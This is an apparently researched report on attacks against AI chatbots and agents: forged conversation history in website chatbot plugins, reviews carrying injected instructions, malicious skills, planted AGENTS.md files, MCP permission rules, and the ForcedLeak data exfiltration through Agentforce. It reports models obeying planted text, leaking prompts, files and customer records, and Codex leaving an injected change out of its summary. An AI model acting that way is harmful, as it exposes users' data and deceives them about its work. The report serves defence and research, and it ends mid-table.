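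About 8,000 of the sites in the August 2024 list used one of these eight plugins, but not all of their chatbots worked. For three of the plugins, including the two most widely used, the researchers' automated check found that 76%, 53% and 96% of the chatbots worked. At those rates, roughly 4,700 of the 6,800 sites using these three plugins had a working chatbot.

Owners had little chance of noticing a forgery. None of the eight plugins showed the forged messages in its administration pages. With three of them, owners could find the messages in the model provider's logs, but only if they knew to look there.

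### How much the forgery helped an attacker

The researchers first tested the weakness on 300 randomly chosen websites that used the most popular plugin. They asked each chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which models normally refuse to do. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites. The request worked on 55% when they added a forged assistant message and on 56% when they added a forged system message. At least one method worked on 219 sites, or 73%.

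For tests that could do more harm, they built a copy of a typical chatbot and gave it 35 product pages from a real seller of water bottles. They tried to make it reveal its system prompt, write computer code, or misuse a tool that sent notifications to the company's workplace chat. A visitor who got the chatbot to write code unrelated to the shop's products would be using a model at the shop's expense. In the notification test, the attacker tried to send a malicious link to a channel that the whole company could read.

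The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with three system prompts based on ones from real sites. The first gave the chatbot a role but few firm limits, the second prohibited unrelated tasks, and the third explicitly prohibited coding. They ran every combination ten times. The table gives the average success rates for the five OpenAI models, the only ones that accepted additional system messages.

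| Attacker's aim | System prompt | Ordinary visitor message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Few limits | 12% | 34% | 54% |
| | No unrelated tasks | 0% | 26% | 60% |
| | No coding | 0% | 32% | 60% |
| Write code | Few limits | 0% | 52% | 98% |
| | No unrelated tasks | 0% | 22% | 62% |
| | No coding | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Few limits | 2% | 4% | 30% |
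| | No unrelated tasks | 0% | 34% | 40% |
| | No coding | 2% | 36% | 60% |

The study summarises the overall effect as making unintended behaviour 3 to 8 times as likely. That range is only a rough guide to any particular chatbot. The effect varied with the model and the attacker's aim, and many of the attacks in the table never worked from an ordinary message, so no ratio can be calculated for them.

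Google's Gemini models misused the notification tool in every run with an ordinary visitor message, under all three system prompts. Protecting the conversation history would not have prevented this attack. The three Anthropic models misused the tool at an average rate of 33% to 40% with an ordinary message and 73% to 100% with a forged assistant message.

A stricter system prompt helped against coding requests but not against misuse of the tool. The researchers conclude that tools need their own protective instructions. They had a language model rewrite the tool instructions to include rules against hijacking, and attack success fell by 40–75%. The conference's reviewers cautioned that the study did not show how well its defences would hold against attackers who adapt to them.

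The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages do not describe the newest ones. The researchers chose the most effective of five wordings for each attack, which tends to raise the rates, but they did not use the most advanced methods. The comparison between labels is more informative than any single rate, because the attacker's aim and the model stayed the same while the apparent source of the message changed.

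Tools make these attacks more serious for a business. The most popular plugin added support for tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 of its chatbots with tools switched on. Of these, 42 had custom tools, and leaked descriptions suggested they could look up orders, query databases or help recover passwords. The researchers did not test such tools on live sites because doing so could have changed real records.

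### Customer reviews among the shop's own words

An attacker who forges the conversation history has to take part in the conversation, but a malicious product review can affect other customers' conversations until somebody removes it from the chatbot's stored text.

Fifteen of the 17 plugins collected text written by outsiders as well as the site owner's. They removed the page's formatting and kept the visible words, so a product description and a stranger's comment became one body of text. When a visitor asked about the product, the plugin searched this text for relevant passages and added them to the context window.

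Tool results, which carry no authority, are the safest place for such passages, but only one of the 15 plugins put them there. Seven put them in system messages, four in messages from the assistant and three in messages from the visitor. The researchers could not see the requests from most of the hosted plugins, so they inferred the placement by questioning the chatbot.

To estimate how many shops were exposed, the researchers randomly chose 100 e-commerce sites with working chatbots from the most popular plugin. Forty-one accepted reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. Without planting anything on the sites, the researchers asked those 36 chatbots about particular customers' complaints, and 13 gave details that came from the reviews.

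The study reports that about 13% of e-commerce sites had already exposed their chatbots to outsiders' text, though this does not mean that anyone had attacked those sites. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 21%, and it might differ for other plugins. The researchers think they probably underestimated the exposure, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

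### A review that promotes a competitor

In the laboratory, the researchers added a malicious review to a product page on their copy of the water-bottle shop. The review contained an instruction to search the web for a competing brand and show the results. An ordinary customer then asked about the product. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the chatbot searched for the competitor and included links from the results in its answer. Because the chatbot already had permission to search, the attacker only needed to be able to post a review.

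The researchers varied where the plugin put the review and whether it enclosed the collected text in tags that marked it as data. The table gives average success rates across the 11 models, except in the row for separate system messages, which covers only the five OpenAI models.

| Where the review appeared | Few limits, no tags | No unrelated tasks, no tags | No unrelated tasks, with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
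| At the end of the system prompt | 41% | 35% | 30% |
| In a separate system message | 38% | 24% | 2% |
| In an assistant message | 15% | 10% | 21% |
| In a visitor message | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| In a tool result | 13% | 6% | 9% |

Tool results were the safest place overall, though not completely safe. Results for the other places did not neatly follow the official order of authority, since reviews in visitor messages worked more often than those in assistant messages. Tags helped only in some places.

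The averages also hide large differences between models. With the least restrictive prompt and no tags, Claude Sonnet 4 promoted the competitor in 9 of 10 runs when the review was at the end of the system prompt, but in only 1 of 10 when it was in a tool result. OpenAI's o4-mini promoted it in all 10 runs with the review in the system prompt and in none with the review in a tool result. The smaller GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku never promoted it in either condition. The researchers suggest that the more capable models were better at following extra instructions in the system prompt, including ones that should not have been there.

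An owner who upgraded to a better model could therefore have made this attack more effective without changing anything else. The customer would see only a chatbot recommending another shop's bottles. Only two of the affected plugins showed the passages used to produce an answer in their logs. Most recorded the question and the answer but not those passages, so the owner would have trouble tracing the recommendation to a review.

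### What the makers fixed

In October 2024 the researchers reported the forged-history weakness to the makers of all eight affected plugins. Four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved message handling to its own server and introduced stricter prompt templates, which also prohibited coding. Another began to log a warning when it detected a forged message, without blocking the message, and explained that some customers' workflows depended on changing messages. The other six had not fixed the weakness when the researchers wrote their paper.

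The seven plugins without a full fix ran on about 5,700 sites in April 2025, according to the study's counts for each plugin. The researchers also reported the problem with text written by outsiders to the makers of the two most popular plugins, and neither had acted.

The study does not name the plugins, but the public release notes of AI Engine, a WordPress plugin, show how long a similar repair can take. According to heise online's *WordPress Plugin AI Engine*, more than 100,000 websites use the plugin, though it also has functions other than chatbots. The release notes in Meow Apps' *AI Engine* show that version 2.6.8, released on 13 November 2024, added a check for altered system and assistant messages. The check was still experimental and wrote an entry to a log.

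More than 20 months later, on 27 July 2026, version 3.6.3 stopped public chatbots from trusting instructions or messages supplied by the browser, according to Meow Apps' *Changelog* (2026). The update also fixed a fault that could put a draft or private page into the prompt. A visitor's browser could supply the page's ID, and the plugin had not checked whether the visitor was allowed to read that page.

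Even when the history is kept on a server, a plugin has to verify both that the messages are genuine and that the person requesting them is entitled to see them. Before version 3.5.5, AI Engine did not check who owned a stored conversation. WPScan's *AI Engine < 3.5.5* (2026) explains that a user with a basic account could supply another conversation's identifier, read that conversation and take over its record.

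Release notes from Meow Apps (2026) describe a fix on 23 October for shortcodes, the short tags that place a chatbot on a page. In some circumstances, a shortcode could replace a live chatbot's prompt, model or API key. The same release stopped contributors, who can write posts but not publish them, from taking over a live chatbot through a preview feature. Before these fixes, a site could therefore have been running a different system prompt from the one its owner had read and approved.

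### What each party could have checked

The plugin's maker was best placed to find both weaknesses. A tester could have changed one message in the browser's request and checked whether the server accepted it. Storing the history on the server or digitally signing each genuine message would have stopped this kind of forgery. The maker could also have read a complete request to the model and seen that a customer's review in the collected pages had the system label.

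There was less that owners could have done, but none of it required understanding the code. They could have asked their chatbot about a complaint in an existing review, as the researchers did. If it answered correctly, outsiders' text was reaching the model, and the owner could have limited the chatbot to hand-written product information or switched off its tools. Owners with their own API keys could also have compared the provider's logs with the prompt in the plugin's settings. Since a November 2026 update, one of AI Engine's administration tools has shown a chatbot's instructions as the model receives them, which gives owners some help with this comparison.

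A shop can keep reviews on its website and still keep them out of its chatbot. The researchers built a program that finds the parts of a page where outsiders write, so that the plugin can leave them out. Tested on three pages from each of ten shops, it found the right sections with one false alarm, at about five cents a page. The test was small, but the price suggests that cost alone does not explain why plugins mix outsiders' text with the shop's own.

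The model provider had the least information about where the text came from, because it received a valid request from the plugin's account and could not tell whether the shop or a visitor had written a system message. It could still limit what a request may contain. Anthropic's and Google's interfaces accepted only one system message at the time of the study, so attempts to add another usually produced an error, but forged assistant messages still worked on some of their models. Providers can also store conversations themselves, as OpenAI did with its Threads feature, but the plugin's maker has to choose to use such a feature.

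The customer could check almost nothing, because they see only the chatbot's replies. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies what happens when the website's operator takes advantage of the customer by giving the chatbot a hidden goal and letting it offer harmful advice. Protecting the prompt from outsiders would not help in that case, because the operator is entitled to write it.

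## Skills and instruction files: add-ons made of prompt text

A business installs a skill so that the model will follow the text in it, whereas the chatbot plugins let outsiders' text into the prompt through careless design. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* describes a skill as a folder that holds the instructions in a SKILL.md file, along with any scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open standard in late 2025, and other companies' agents, including OpenAI's Codex, now use it. Anyone can write a skill, and public marketplaces list well over 100,000 of them.

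### How a skill loads and acts

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm installs an invoicing skill from a marketplace. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), skills load in three levels, so that the context window contains only what the task needs:

1. The SKILL.md file begins with the skill's name and a short description of when to use it. The model always has this summary, even when the bookkeeper is working on something else.
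2. When the bookkeeper asks the assistant to send an invoice, the request matches the description and the full instructions load. They might tell the model to compare the amount with the order before sending anything.
3. During the work, the model may open a reference document or run a bundled script, for example to calculate tax. The script's output enters the context window, but its code need not.

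A skill tells the model how to do a job with the tools it has, whereas a tool server gives it new tools. A skill can affect how the model uses the mail server without being granted any scopes, just as a poisoned tool definition can. If the skill includes a script, that script may also run with the agent's access to files and the network.

*MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, identifies three places where harmful content can sit.

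| Part of the skill | What a malicious author could do with it | What a reviewer would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | Make the model choose this skill over others | Compare it with the summaries of similar skills |
| Instructions | Redirect the model's work | Read the whole file, knowing how the task should go |
| Scripts | Steal or damage data directly | Read the code or run it in isolation |

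*SkillScreen* (2026) presents a detector that scores a skill's text before use and sends suspicious skills to a person. It can catch an attack in the instructions or in a set-up step they prescribe, but finding harmful behaviour that exists only in a bundled script requires separate analysis of the code.

### What a log can and cannot show

When the assistant sends an invoice, the host can log the tool's name, the recipient, the message and the server's reply. An investigator can compare this record with the mail server's log. An instruction leaves no comparable record of its effect. *Lethal by Design*, a spring 2026 report from Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents, emphasises this difference. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* explains that a business can see that a skill has loaded and that the agent later deleted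 a file, but can only guess which instruction, if any, caused the deletion.

Omissions are even harder to trace. If the invoicing skill exempted amounts under €500 from checking, the log would show the skill loading and the invoice going out, but would have no entry for the check the model skipped.

Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* goes further and overstates the problem, claiming that an agent's reasoning produces no structured logs and leaves almost no forensic trail. A host can store the exact text of every skill it loads and the tool calls that follow, and these records may give an investigator a good idea of what went wrong. To test that idea, the business could run the same task many times with and without the suspect instruction. This would show whether the instruction makes the behaviour more likely, but not whether it caused the original incident.

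The same difficulty affects MCP servers, because they also supply text. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, the addition tool's description led the model to change the email's recipient, but a log of tool calls would have shown only the call to the mail tool. Noma's contrast is therefore more accurate when drawn between calls and text than between servers and skills.

Marketplace ratings are a limited guide to how well a skill works. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined skills for software engineering and found that marketplaces mainly assess the quality of a skill's files. In one set of safety ratings, 81.9% of the skills were "Good", 18.1% were "Average" and none were "Poor". The marketplace may have removed the worst skills first, but buyers still learn little from ratings that no skill fails. The study calls for evaluations that test whether an outcome can be attributed to a skill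 and whether a failure can be located.

### Noma's comparison of skills and servers

Noma's researchers checked hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for eight categories of risky capability. According to Help Net Security, most of the widely used skills had at least one risky characteristic, and most of the servers organisations had deployed had high-risk capabilities. The most common risk in both groups was the ability to change data or the state of a system. A typical business had well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents.

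daily.dev's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing*, an aggregator's short summary, gives more exact shares: 76% of MCP servers had high-risk capabilities, and 60% of both servers and skills could make irreversible changes. These second-hand figures need some caution. The same summary lists a file wipe by Amazon Q as a real incident, although AWS said that an error had stopped the planted code from working.

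The shares also measure what an add-on can do, not what its author intends. A mail server has to be able to send mail, and an accounts tool is of limited use if it can't change records. Noma's finding about combinations is more informative. Half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally could also read untrusted text and access sensitive data. Together, these abilities are all an attacker needs to find a secret and send it out using planted text.

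One of Noma's examples, ContextCrush, combined these capabilities in Cursor. A programmer asked for help, and the agent fetched documentation that contained hidden instructions. The agent then read local files and copied their contents into a GitHub issue that the attacker controlled, while the programmer saw only ordinary coding assistance.

According to Noma, skills have one advantage over servers. A skill is usually a static file that someone must update by hand, while a server set to use its latest version may download new code each time the agent starts. If the firm had copied and read its invoicing skill, the skill could not have changed overnight as postmark-mcp did.

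How far this protects a business depends on how the skill was installed and what it contains. If the skill came bundled with a plugin, a plugin update may replace it. A skill can also direct the agent to material stored elsewhere, which may change while the approved file stays the same. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) warns of a related trick, in which a harmless-looking skill instructs the agent to download a second, openly malicious one. A reviewer therefore has to check what the skill links to and downloads, as well as its text.

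### How many public skills are malicious

Estimates of how many marketplace skills are dangerous range from a quarter to far less than 1%, mainly because researchers have counted different things. SkillProbe cites an audit by Liu and colleagues that looked for vulnerabilities. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a follow-up, looked for malicious skills and confirmed them by their behaviour. The attention study used a two-stage program to locate and judge suspicious passages, and people then reviewed a sample of the skills it flagged.

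| Study | Skills collected | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' audit | 31,132 | Skills with at least one vulnerability, from 14 patterns | 26.1% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Skills with confirmed malicious behaviour | 157, or 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | Skills that hid a malicious purpose behind a legitimate one | 82 |

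A vulnerable skill may just be carelessly written. *Inside the Skill Market* lists problems such as overly broad instructions, unclear permissions and exposed credentials, none of which proves that the author meant harm. The 26.1% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many skills are malicious. Skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to be vulnerable, which suggests checking those first.

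The 157 confirmed cases are much stronger evidence of malice, but a study that counts only confirmed behaviour will miss skills whose harmful behaviour it does not trigger. Dividing the 82 in the last row by 134,934 would not give a valid rate, because people reviewed only a sample of the flagged skills. The researchers counted security-testing tools separately. These tools can contain the same commands as an attack, but the person installing them may want those commands.

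These counts don't show how likely a business is to install a malicious skill, which depends on how many people use each one. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) accounted for usage when it sampled 6,309 listings from the marketplaces skillsmp and ClawHub in July and August 2026. It left out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and the unused ones, which put nobody at risk. Publishers in the sample averaged 4.1 listings each on skillsmp and 1.7 on ClawHub, so one publisher's bad habit could appear as several risky skills.

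A few attackers can produce many malicious skills. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, one actor accounted for 54.1% of the observed malicious activity, using templates to impersonate known brands. Similar skills like these can make a detector look better than it is if its developers train it on some and test it on others. To prevent this, one test in *SkillScreen* puts each family of similar malicious skills entirely in either the training data or the test data.

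### Confirmed campaigns and removals

Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports that a team called OpenSourceMalware documented the first coordinated campaign of malicious skills in February 2026. It involved more than 30 skills aimed at users of Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Snyk, which sells security software, says many of these skills relied heavily on prompt injection, which conventional malware scanners often cannot detect.

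Google Cloud describes a similar case involving a malicious settings file for a code editor. Security engines failed to detect the file for several days after someone first submitted it to VirusTotal, Google's file-checking service, though an analyst at Google's security company Mandiant later confirmed that it was malicious. Like a malicious skill, it hid an attack in a text file that a coding tool processes.

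Marketplaces removed all 157 confirmed malicious skills after the researchers disclosed them, although some skills from the February campaign were still available when Snyk published its findings. As with postmark-mcp, taking a skill off a marketplace does not delete copies already installed, so a business needs its own record of which skills it uses and where.

### A planted file that added a tool server

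Agents can also follow instruction files that nobody chose to install. A coding agent looks for a file such as AGENTS.md in the folder where it starts work and treats it as guidance for the project. Anyone who can write to that folder can therefore add text to the agent's prompt.

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder, with instructions meant to make Codex install malware. In tests, Codex followed the instructions in more than 90% of attempts and added to its settings a tool server that would load in every later session, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). A different file led Claude Code to expose the user's login token in about 50% of attempts.

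The attacks were different, so these rates do not measure which product is safer overall, though Forever did find Claude Code much harder to fool. Most of the tests replaced the malware with a harmless program. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and says its software stopped the original attack before any code ran.

Forever says in its summary that the attack does not require anyone to click or make a mistake, but the user does have to start an agent in the Downloads folder. David (2026) adds in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever could not determine how the customer's file got there. The company showed that a website could put one in the folder, but not that a website did so in this case. About half of Forever's customers run an agent in Downloads at least sometimes, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports more than 1,300 Claude Code starts there.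 These figures come from Forever's customers, who may not be typical.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents are meant to follow instruction files. Help Net Security quotes no response from either company. OpenAI did respond to an earlier finding in NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. NVIDIA's researchers built a malicious code library that wrote its own AGENTS.md file, which led Codex to add a five-minute delay to a program and leave the change out of its summary.

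OpenAI concluded that this did not significantly increase the risk that a compromised library already poses. That is reasonable with respect to access, because such a library can run code without the agent's help. But the file also affected what the programmer learned about the work. A programmer who relied on Codex's summary would have missed the delay, but could have found it by comparing the old and new code.

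### Checks before and after installation

A bookkeeper may review an invoicing skill better than a security engineer, who might not notice that the procedure skips a normal check. Forever recommends reading any instruction file that came from someone else, including those in copied code projects, and never starting agents in the Downloads folder. NVIDIA also suggests monitoring instruction files for unexpected changes, which would help catch edits made after a review.

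Deleting a planted file may not undo its effects. The tool server that Codex added would remain in Codex's settings, so an investigator has to check them for unfamiliar servers and addresses. Forever also advises replacing the user's login token, because a stolen token can give an attacker access to the account even after the file is deleted.

Noma recommends auditing the text of skills before use, but assumes that some harmful instructions will get through. It therefore advises businesses to limit an agent's tools, require a person's approval for irreversible actions, and give the agent temporary credentials tied to the individual user instead of a shared account with broad access. For the invoicing skill, the host could require the bookkeeper to approve the recipient and amount before every message goes out, and enforce this outside the model so that the skill's text could not switch it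 off.

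## What connected tools are allowed to do: MCP's permission rules and an Agentforce leak

A malicious skill or tool description can only misuse access that somebody has already granted, so the possible damage depends on what the connected tools are allowed to do. When the bookkeeper's firm connects an accounts server, the server might use one person's permissions, a shared account, a key, or all the rights of the bookkeeper's own computer account.

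### Tokens, shared accounts, keys and local programs

A delegated token is usually the narrowest of these. The bookkeeper signs in to the accounts service, sees which scopes the assistant is requesting and approves them. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that the client sends with each request. The token represents one person and carries only the approved scopes. The service can cancel it without changing anyone's password. The standard for this exchange is OAuth, which many "sign in with" buttons on websites also use.

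With a shared service credential, everyone's requests go through one account. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* describes security plugins for Microsoft's Copilot that can work this way. An administrator creates an account in the outside application and uploads its username and password to Microsoft, and Copilot sends both with every request. Okta, which sells identity software, points out that these accounts cannot use multifactor authentication and often have broad access to sensitive data. Employees may therefore be able to use Copilot to see records they could not open directly, and the outside application's log may show only the shared account.

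A static key also works for anyone who holds it, usually until somebody replaces it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that developers often use keys for servers with a single user or a manual set-up. Keys offer no standard way for each employee to sign in and consent.

A local server is a program the host starts on the user's computer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) tells these servers to take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. Even without credentials, a local server can normally open any file the user can open, unless the host or operating system confines it. OAuth scopes limit what other services will accept from the program, but not what it does on the user's computer.

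### How a remote server's permissions grow

For a remote server that follows the July 2026 rules, the bookkeeper's token is issued and used like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The accounts server refuses it, points to the authorisation server that issues its tokens, and should name the scopes the request needs.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server and opens the bookkeeper's browser.
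3. The bookkeeper signs in and approves the scopes. The browser carries a one-time code back to the client.
4. The client exchanges the code for a token and attaches the token to every later request.
5. If a later task needs more, such as changing an invoice instead of reading it, the accounts server refuses and names the missing scope. The client then asks for a new token.

This lets the assistant start with little access, but its access tends to grow. Model Context Protocol advises clients to request the new scope together with all earlier ones, so that the bookkeeper does not lose permissions needed for other tasks. The procedure has no step for giving a scope back. After a few months, a token that began with read access could cover every action the bookkeeper has ever needed.

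The server's author also influences which scopes the client first requests. If the server names no scopes when it refuses access, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain the minimum for basic use, but the author alone decides what goes on it. The client may also seek a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking the bookkeeper again.

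Each token is valid for only one server. The client must name that server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass tokens on. A malicious unit converter therefore could not collect a token and use it on the accounts server. It could still influence the model through its description, and the model would then call the accounts server with a valid token.

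### Five versions of the rules

MCP began without any of this. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces the changes. The main ones are below.

| Revision | Main change to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules, so each developer decided |
| March 2025 | First rules, based on OAuth 2.1, for servers reached over the web |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to one server |
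| November 2025 | A published metadata document recommended as a way for clients to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Open registration of clients deprecated, and new checks on which authorisation server a reply came from |

Model Context Protocol (2025) made authorisation optional in its March 2025 rules, and it remains optional in the July 2026 revision. Zhou and colleagues call OAuth 2.1 "mandatory" from March 2025, but this is true only for developers who choose to support authorisation. A server that requires no credentials can still comply with the protocol, although Model Context Protocol strongly recommends authorisation for servers that handle users' mail, documents or databases.

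The July revision mostly closes security gaps between parties that do not know each other. A client may use several authorisation servers, and an attacker who runs one could try to get the client to send it a code issued by another. Clients must now compare the issuer's name in the reply with the one they recorded at the start. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), authorisation servers "should" include that name, so a client may still receive replies without it. Clients must also keep credentials from different authorisation servers separate.

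Open registration, formally Dynamic Client Registration, lets a client program register with an authorisation server and receive an identity immediately. Under the method replacing it, the client publishes a document at a web address, listing its name and the addresses where authorisation codes may be sent, and the authorisation server fetches that document. The older method still works for now. Descope, another identity vendor, says authorisation "remains mostly the same" after the revision.

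An optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization may matter more to a business than any of these checks. With it, the company's identity provider (the system through which staff sign in) controls who may use which MCP servers, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. An administrator could then manage access centrally instead of relying on each employee's choices in a browser window.

The July revision also puts the tool's name in a header on each web request. Model Context Protocol notes that a gateway, a checkpoint between the assistant and its servers, can use these headers to authorise calls without reading the full message. A firm could use this to block the tool that deletes invoices. However, a rule based only on names would not catch a redirected message, because a mail tool has the same name whoever the recipient is.

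MCP leaves the maker of the host application to decide which calls need confirmation, how long an approval lasts, what the user sees, and whether a local server runs in a sandbox.

### What surveys found on deployed servers

Zhou and colleagues measured how many remote MCP servers require credentials. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for devices and services on the internet, and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one an MCP handshake, and 7,973 responded correctly. They checked a random sample of 100 of these, and 99 were MCP servers.

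| Access control | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that the researchers checked at random were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The paper does not say how many servers were checked, so readers cannot tell from it how common such cases are. The survey also covers only servers that a public search engine can find, which leaves out those inside company networks.

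Security vendors have found many MCP servers open to anonymous callers, but their counts measure different things. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that about 70% of exposed servers showed their full list of tools to an anonymous caller, and about 42% returned real data when the caller used a tool. In *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg describes every server his team found as insecure. The team checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without authentication. The difference between Wiz's two figures is a reason for caution about Goldberg's claim, because a server may list its tools to anonymous callers without letting them run any.

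The vendors also reported different protocol versions for these servers. Wiz found that nearly all still accepted the 2024 version, while Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found 89.4% of 12,520 services using the March 2025 version in April 2026. Under the old handshake, the caller proposed a version and the server accepted it if it supported that version, so the results may partly reflect what each scanner proposed. Neither figure is good evidence of how many servers lack newer protections.

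Developers can set up OAuth incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use it and confirmed 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in open registration affected 96.6% of the servers. To exploit one such flaw, an attacker registers a program with a return address they control, then persuades an employee to open a link and approve the request. The authorization code goes to the attacker, who may be able to exchange it for access to the employee's account.

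"Every server" refers to a narrow group, though. The researchers considered only the 1,118 servers that advertised open registration, then removed duplicates, broken servers and 316 with strict enterprise access controls. The final group therefore excluded many of the servers most likely to be well protected. The researchers confirmed each flaw by hand but, for ethical reasons, did not carry any attack through to real users' data.

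OX Security's *15,465 MCP Servers, 0 Governance* (September 2026) used directories instead of internet scans to find servers. OX took them from the official MCP registry, GitHub's registry and the marketplace of the coding agent Cline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX found no vetting by the marketplaces. Some listings led to consumer tunnels, services that make a program on somebody's own computer reachable from the internet.

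The listings contained 5,095 different hostnames. Nearly 16% led to machines outside the United States, which matters to a firm with rules about where its data may go but is little help in judging whether a server is safe. More worryingly, over 100 of the hostnames (more than 2%) no longer worked, and some of those were for sale. A buyer could put a new server at the old address, and tying tokens to addresses would not expose the switch, because the address would be correct.

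OX's results also undercut its April advice that businesses install servers only from verified sources, such as GitHub's registry.

### An approval that covered the next file

OX also tested what happens after a user chooses "always allow". It connected a malicious server to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Haiku 3.5. The server first requested a harmless file, and the user approved with "always allow". The server then requested sensitive files, including a .env file, where programmers often keep passwords and keys. Claude Code supplied them without prompting the user again.

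According to OX's summary, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour of "always allow", and that a model's ability to detect malicious content is a best-effort measure, not a security boundary. That describes the product fairly, and the option's wording does warn the user. But the user had judged one file and in effect approved others they had never considered. If the approval had covered only one folder or one session, the user would have been asked again when the server requested the second file.

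Haiku 3.5 dates from 2024, so the test is weak evidence of what current models would do. A newer model might well refuse the second request, but Anthropic's own answer is a reason not to rely on that. If the host's permission already covers the file, only the model's judgement can prevent the server from getting the passwords, and that judgement can vary from one attempt to the next.

### The dispute over servers that start with a command

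Five months earlier, OX and Anthropic had disagreed about a more basic form of approval. A host starts a local server by running a command stored in its settings. Anyone who can change those settings can therefore make the computer run a command of their choice with the host application's rights. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a critical flaw in the design of the official MCP software kits. OX says it ran commands on six live platforms this way.

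Anthropic declined to change the design. According to OX, the company considers the way the kits start servers a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what goes into the settings. Anthropic also told ITPro that the user has to approve the change to the settings file.

This defence holds for a programmer at their own computer. A local server is a program, so something has to start it, and a person who can edit the settings could run the same command without MCP. OX's findings partly support Anthropic. OX lists Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Windsurf as vulnerable, but says that Windsurf was the only one in which the attack needed no action by the user.

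Windsurf is also the clearest counterexample, because the user takes no action and so approves nothing. The defence is weak for shared web applications too. OX reported several products, including Agent Zero and Langchain-Chatchat, in which a stranger could enter the settings through a web page without signing in. The stranger can approve the change, but the command runs on somebody else's server.

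Most of the reported cases therefore look like mistakes by application developers, who let untrusted input reach a function that starts programs. But if many developers make this same mistake, a safer default in the kits would probably prevent some of it. OX proposes that the kits run only approved commands, or only what a server's published manifest describes, and claims that one such change would instantly protect every product built on them.

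That promise is too strong. One of OX's examples, Upsonic, already had a list of approved commands. OX got around it by adding arguments to npx and npm, two permitted programs that can download and run other code. A list in the official kits would also need to control the arguments, and it would break some legitimate servers.

OX's figures for the scale of the problem should also be read with care. The figure of 150 million downloads does not measure how many installations accept settings from strangers, and "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances is an upper estimate. OX advertises its new protections against this problem on the same page. It marked three of the ten products in its table as patched.

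The July revision's list of changes includes nothing about how hosts start local servers, so businesses still depend on each host application to do this safely. A host can show the exact command before it runs, because approval alone gives little protection if the person sees only a server's name. The host can also confine the server so it cannot read unrelated files.

### ForcedLeak: reasonable permissions in a bad combination

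In 2025 researchers at the security vendor Noma found a way to extract customer records from Agentforce, which businesses use to build AI agents on Salesforce's customer database. The method, which they called ForcedLeak, did not depend on MCP or a stolen credential. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives its severity score as 9.4 out of 10.

The attack used Web-to-Lead, a feature that puts an enquiry form on a company's public website and saves each submission as a record of a possible customer, called a lead.

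1. The attacker filled in the form and hid instructions in the description field. This field accepted up to 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*.
2. An employee later asked the agent about the new lead. The description entered the context window, and the agent followed the hidden instructions along with the employee's request.
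3. The agent searched the customer database for other leads and their email addresses, which it had permission to do.
4. The agent's output included an image whose web address contained the stolen details. Requesting the image sent that address, and the details in it, to the owner of the domain.

Salesforce's Content Security Policy, which lists the outside addresses a browser may contact from a page, should have prevented the last step by blocking images from unknown sites. But the list still included my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had expired. Willison recounts that the researchers registered it and showed the lead data arriving in their server's logs.

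Each permission had an ordinary business purpose. The public needs to send enquiries, a sales agent needs to read leads, and pages need to load images from some outside addresses. Any one of the following changes would have stopped the theft.

| Change | Effect on this attack | Cost to the business |
|---|---|---|
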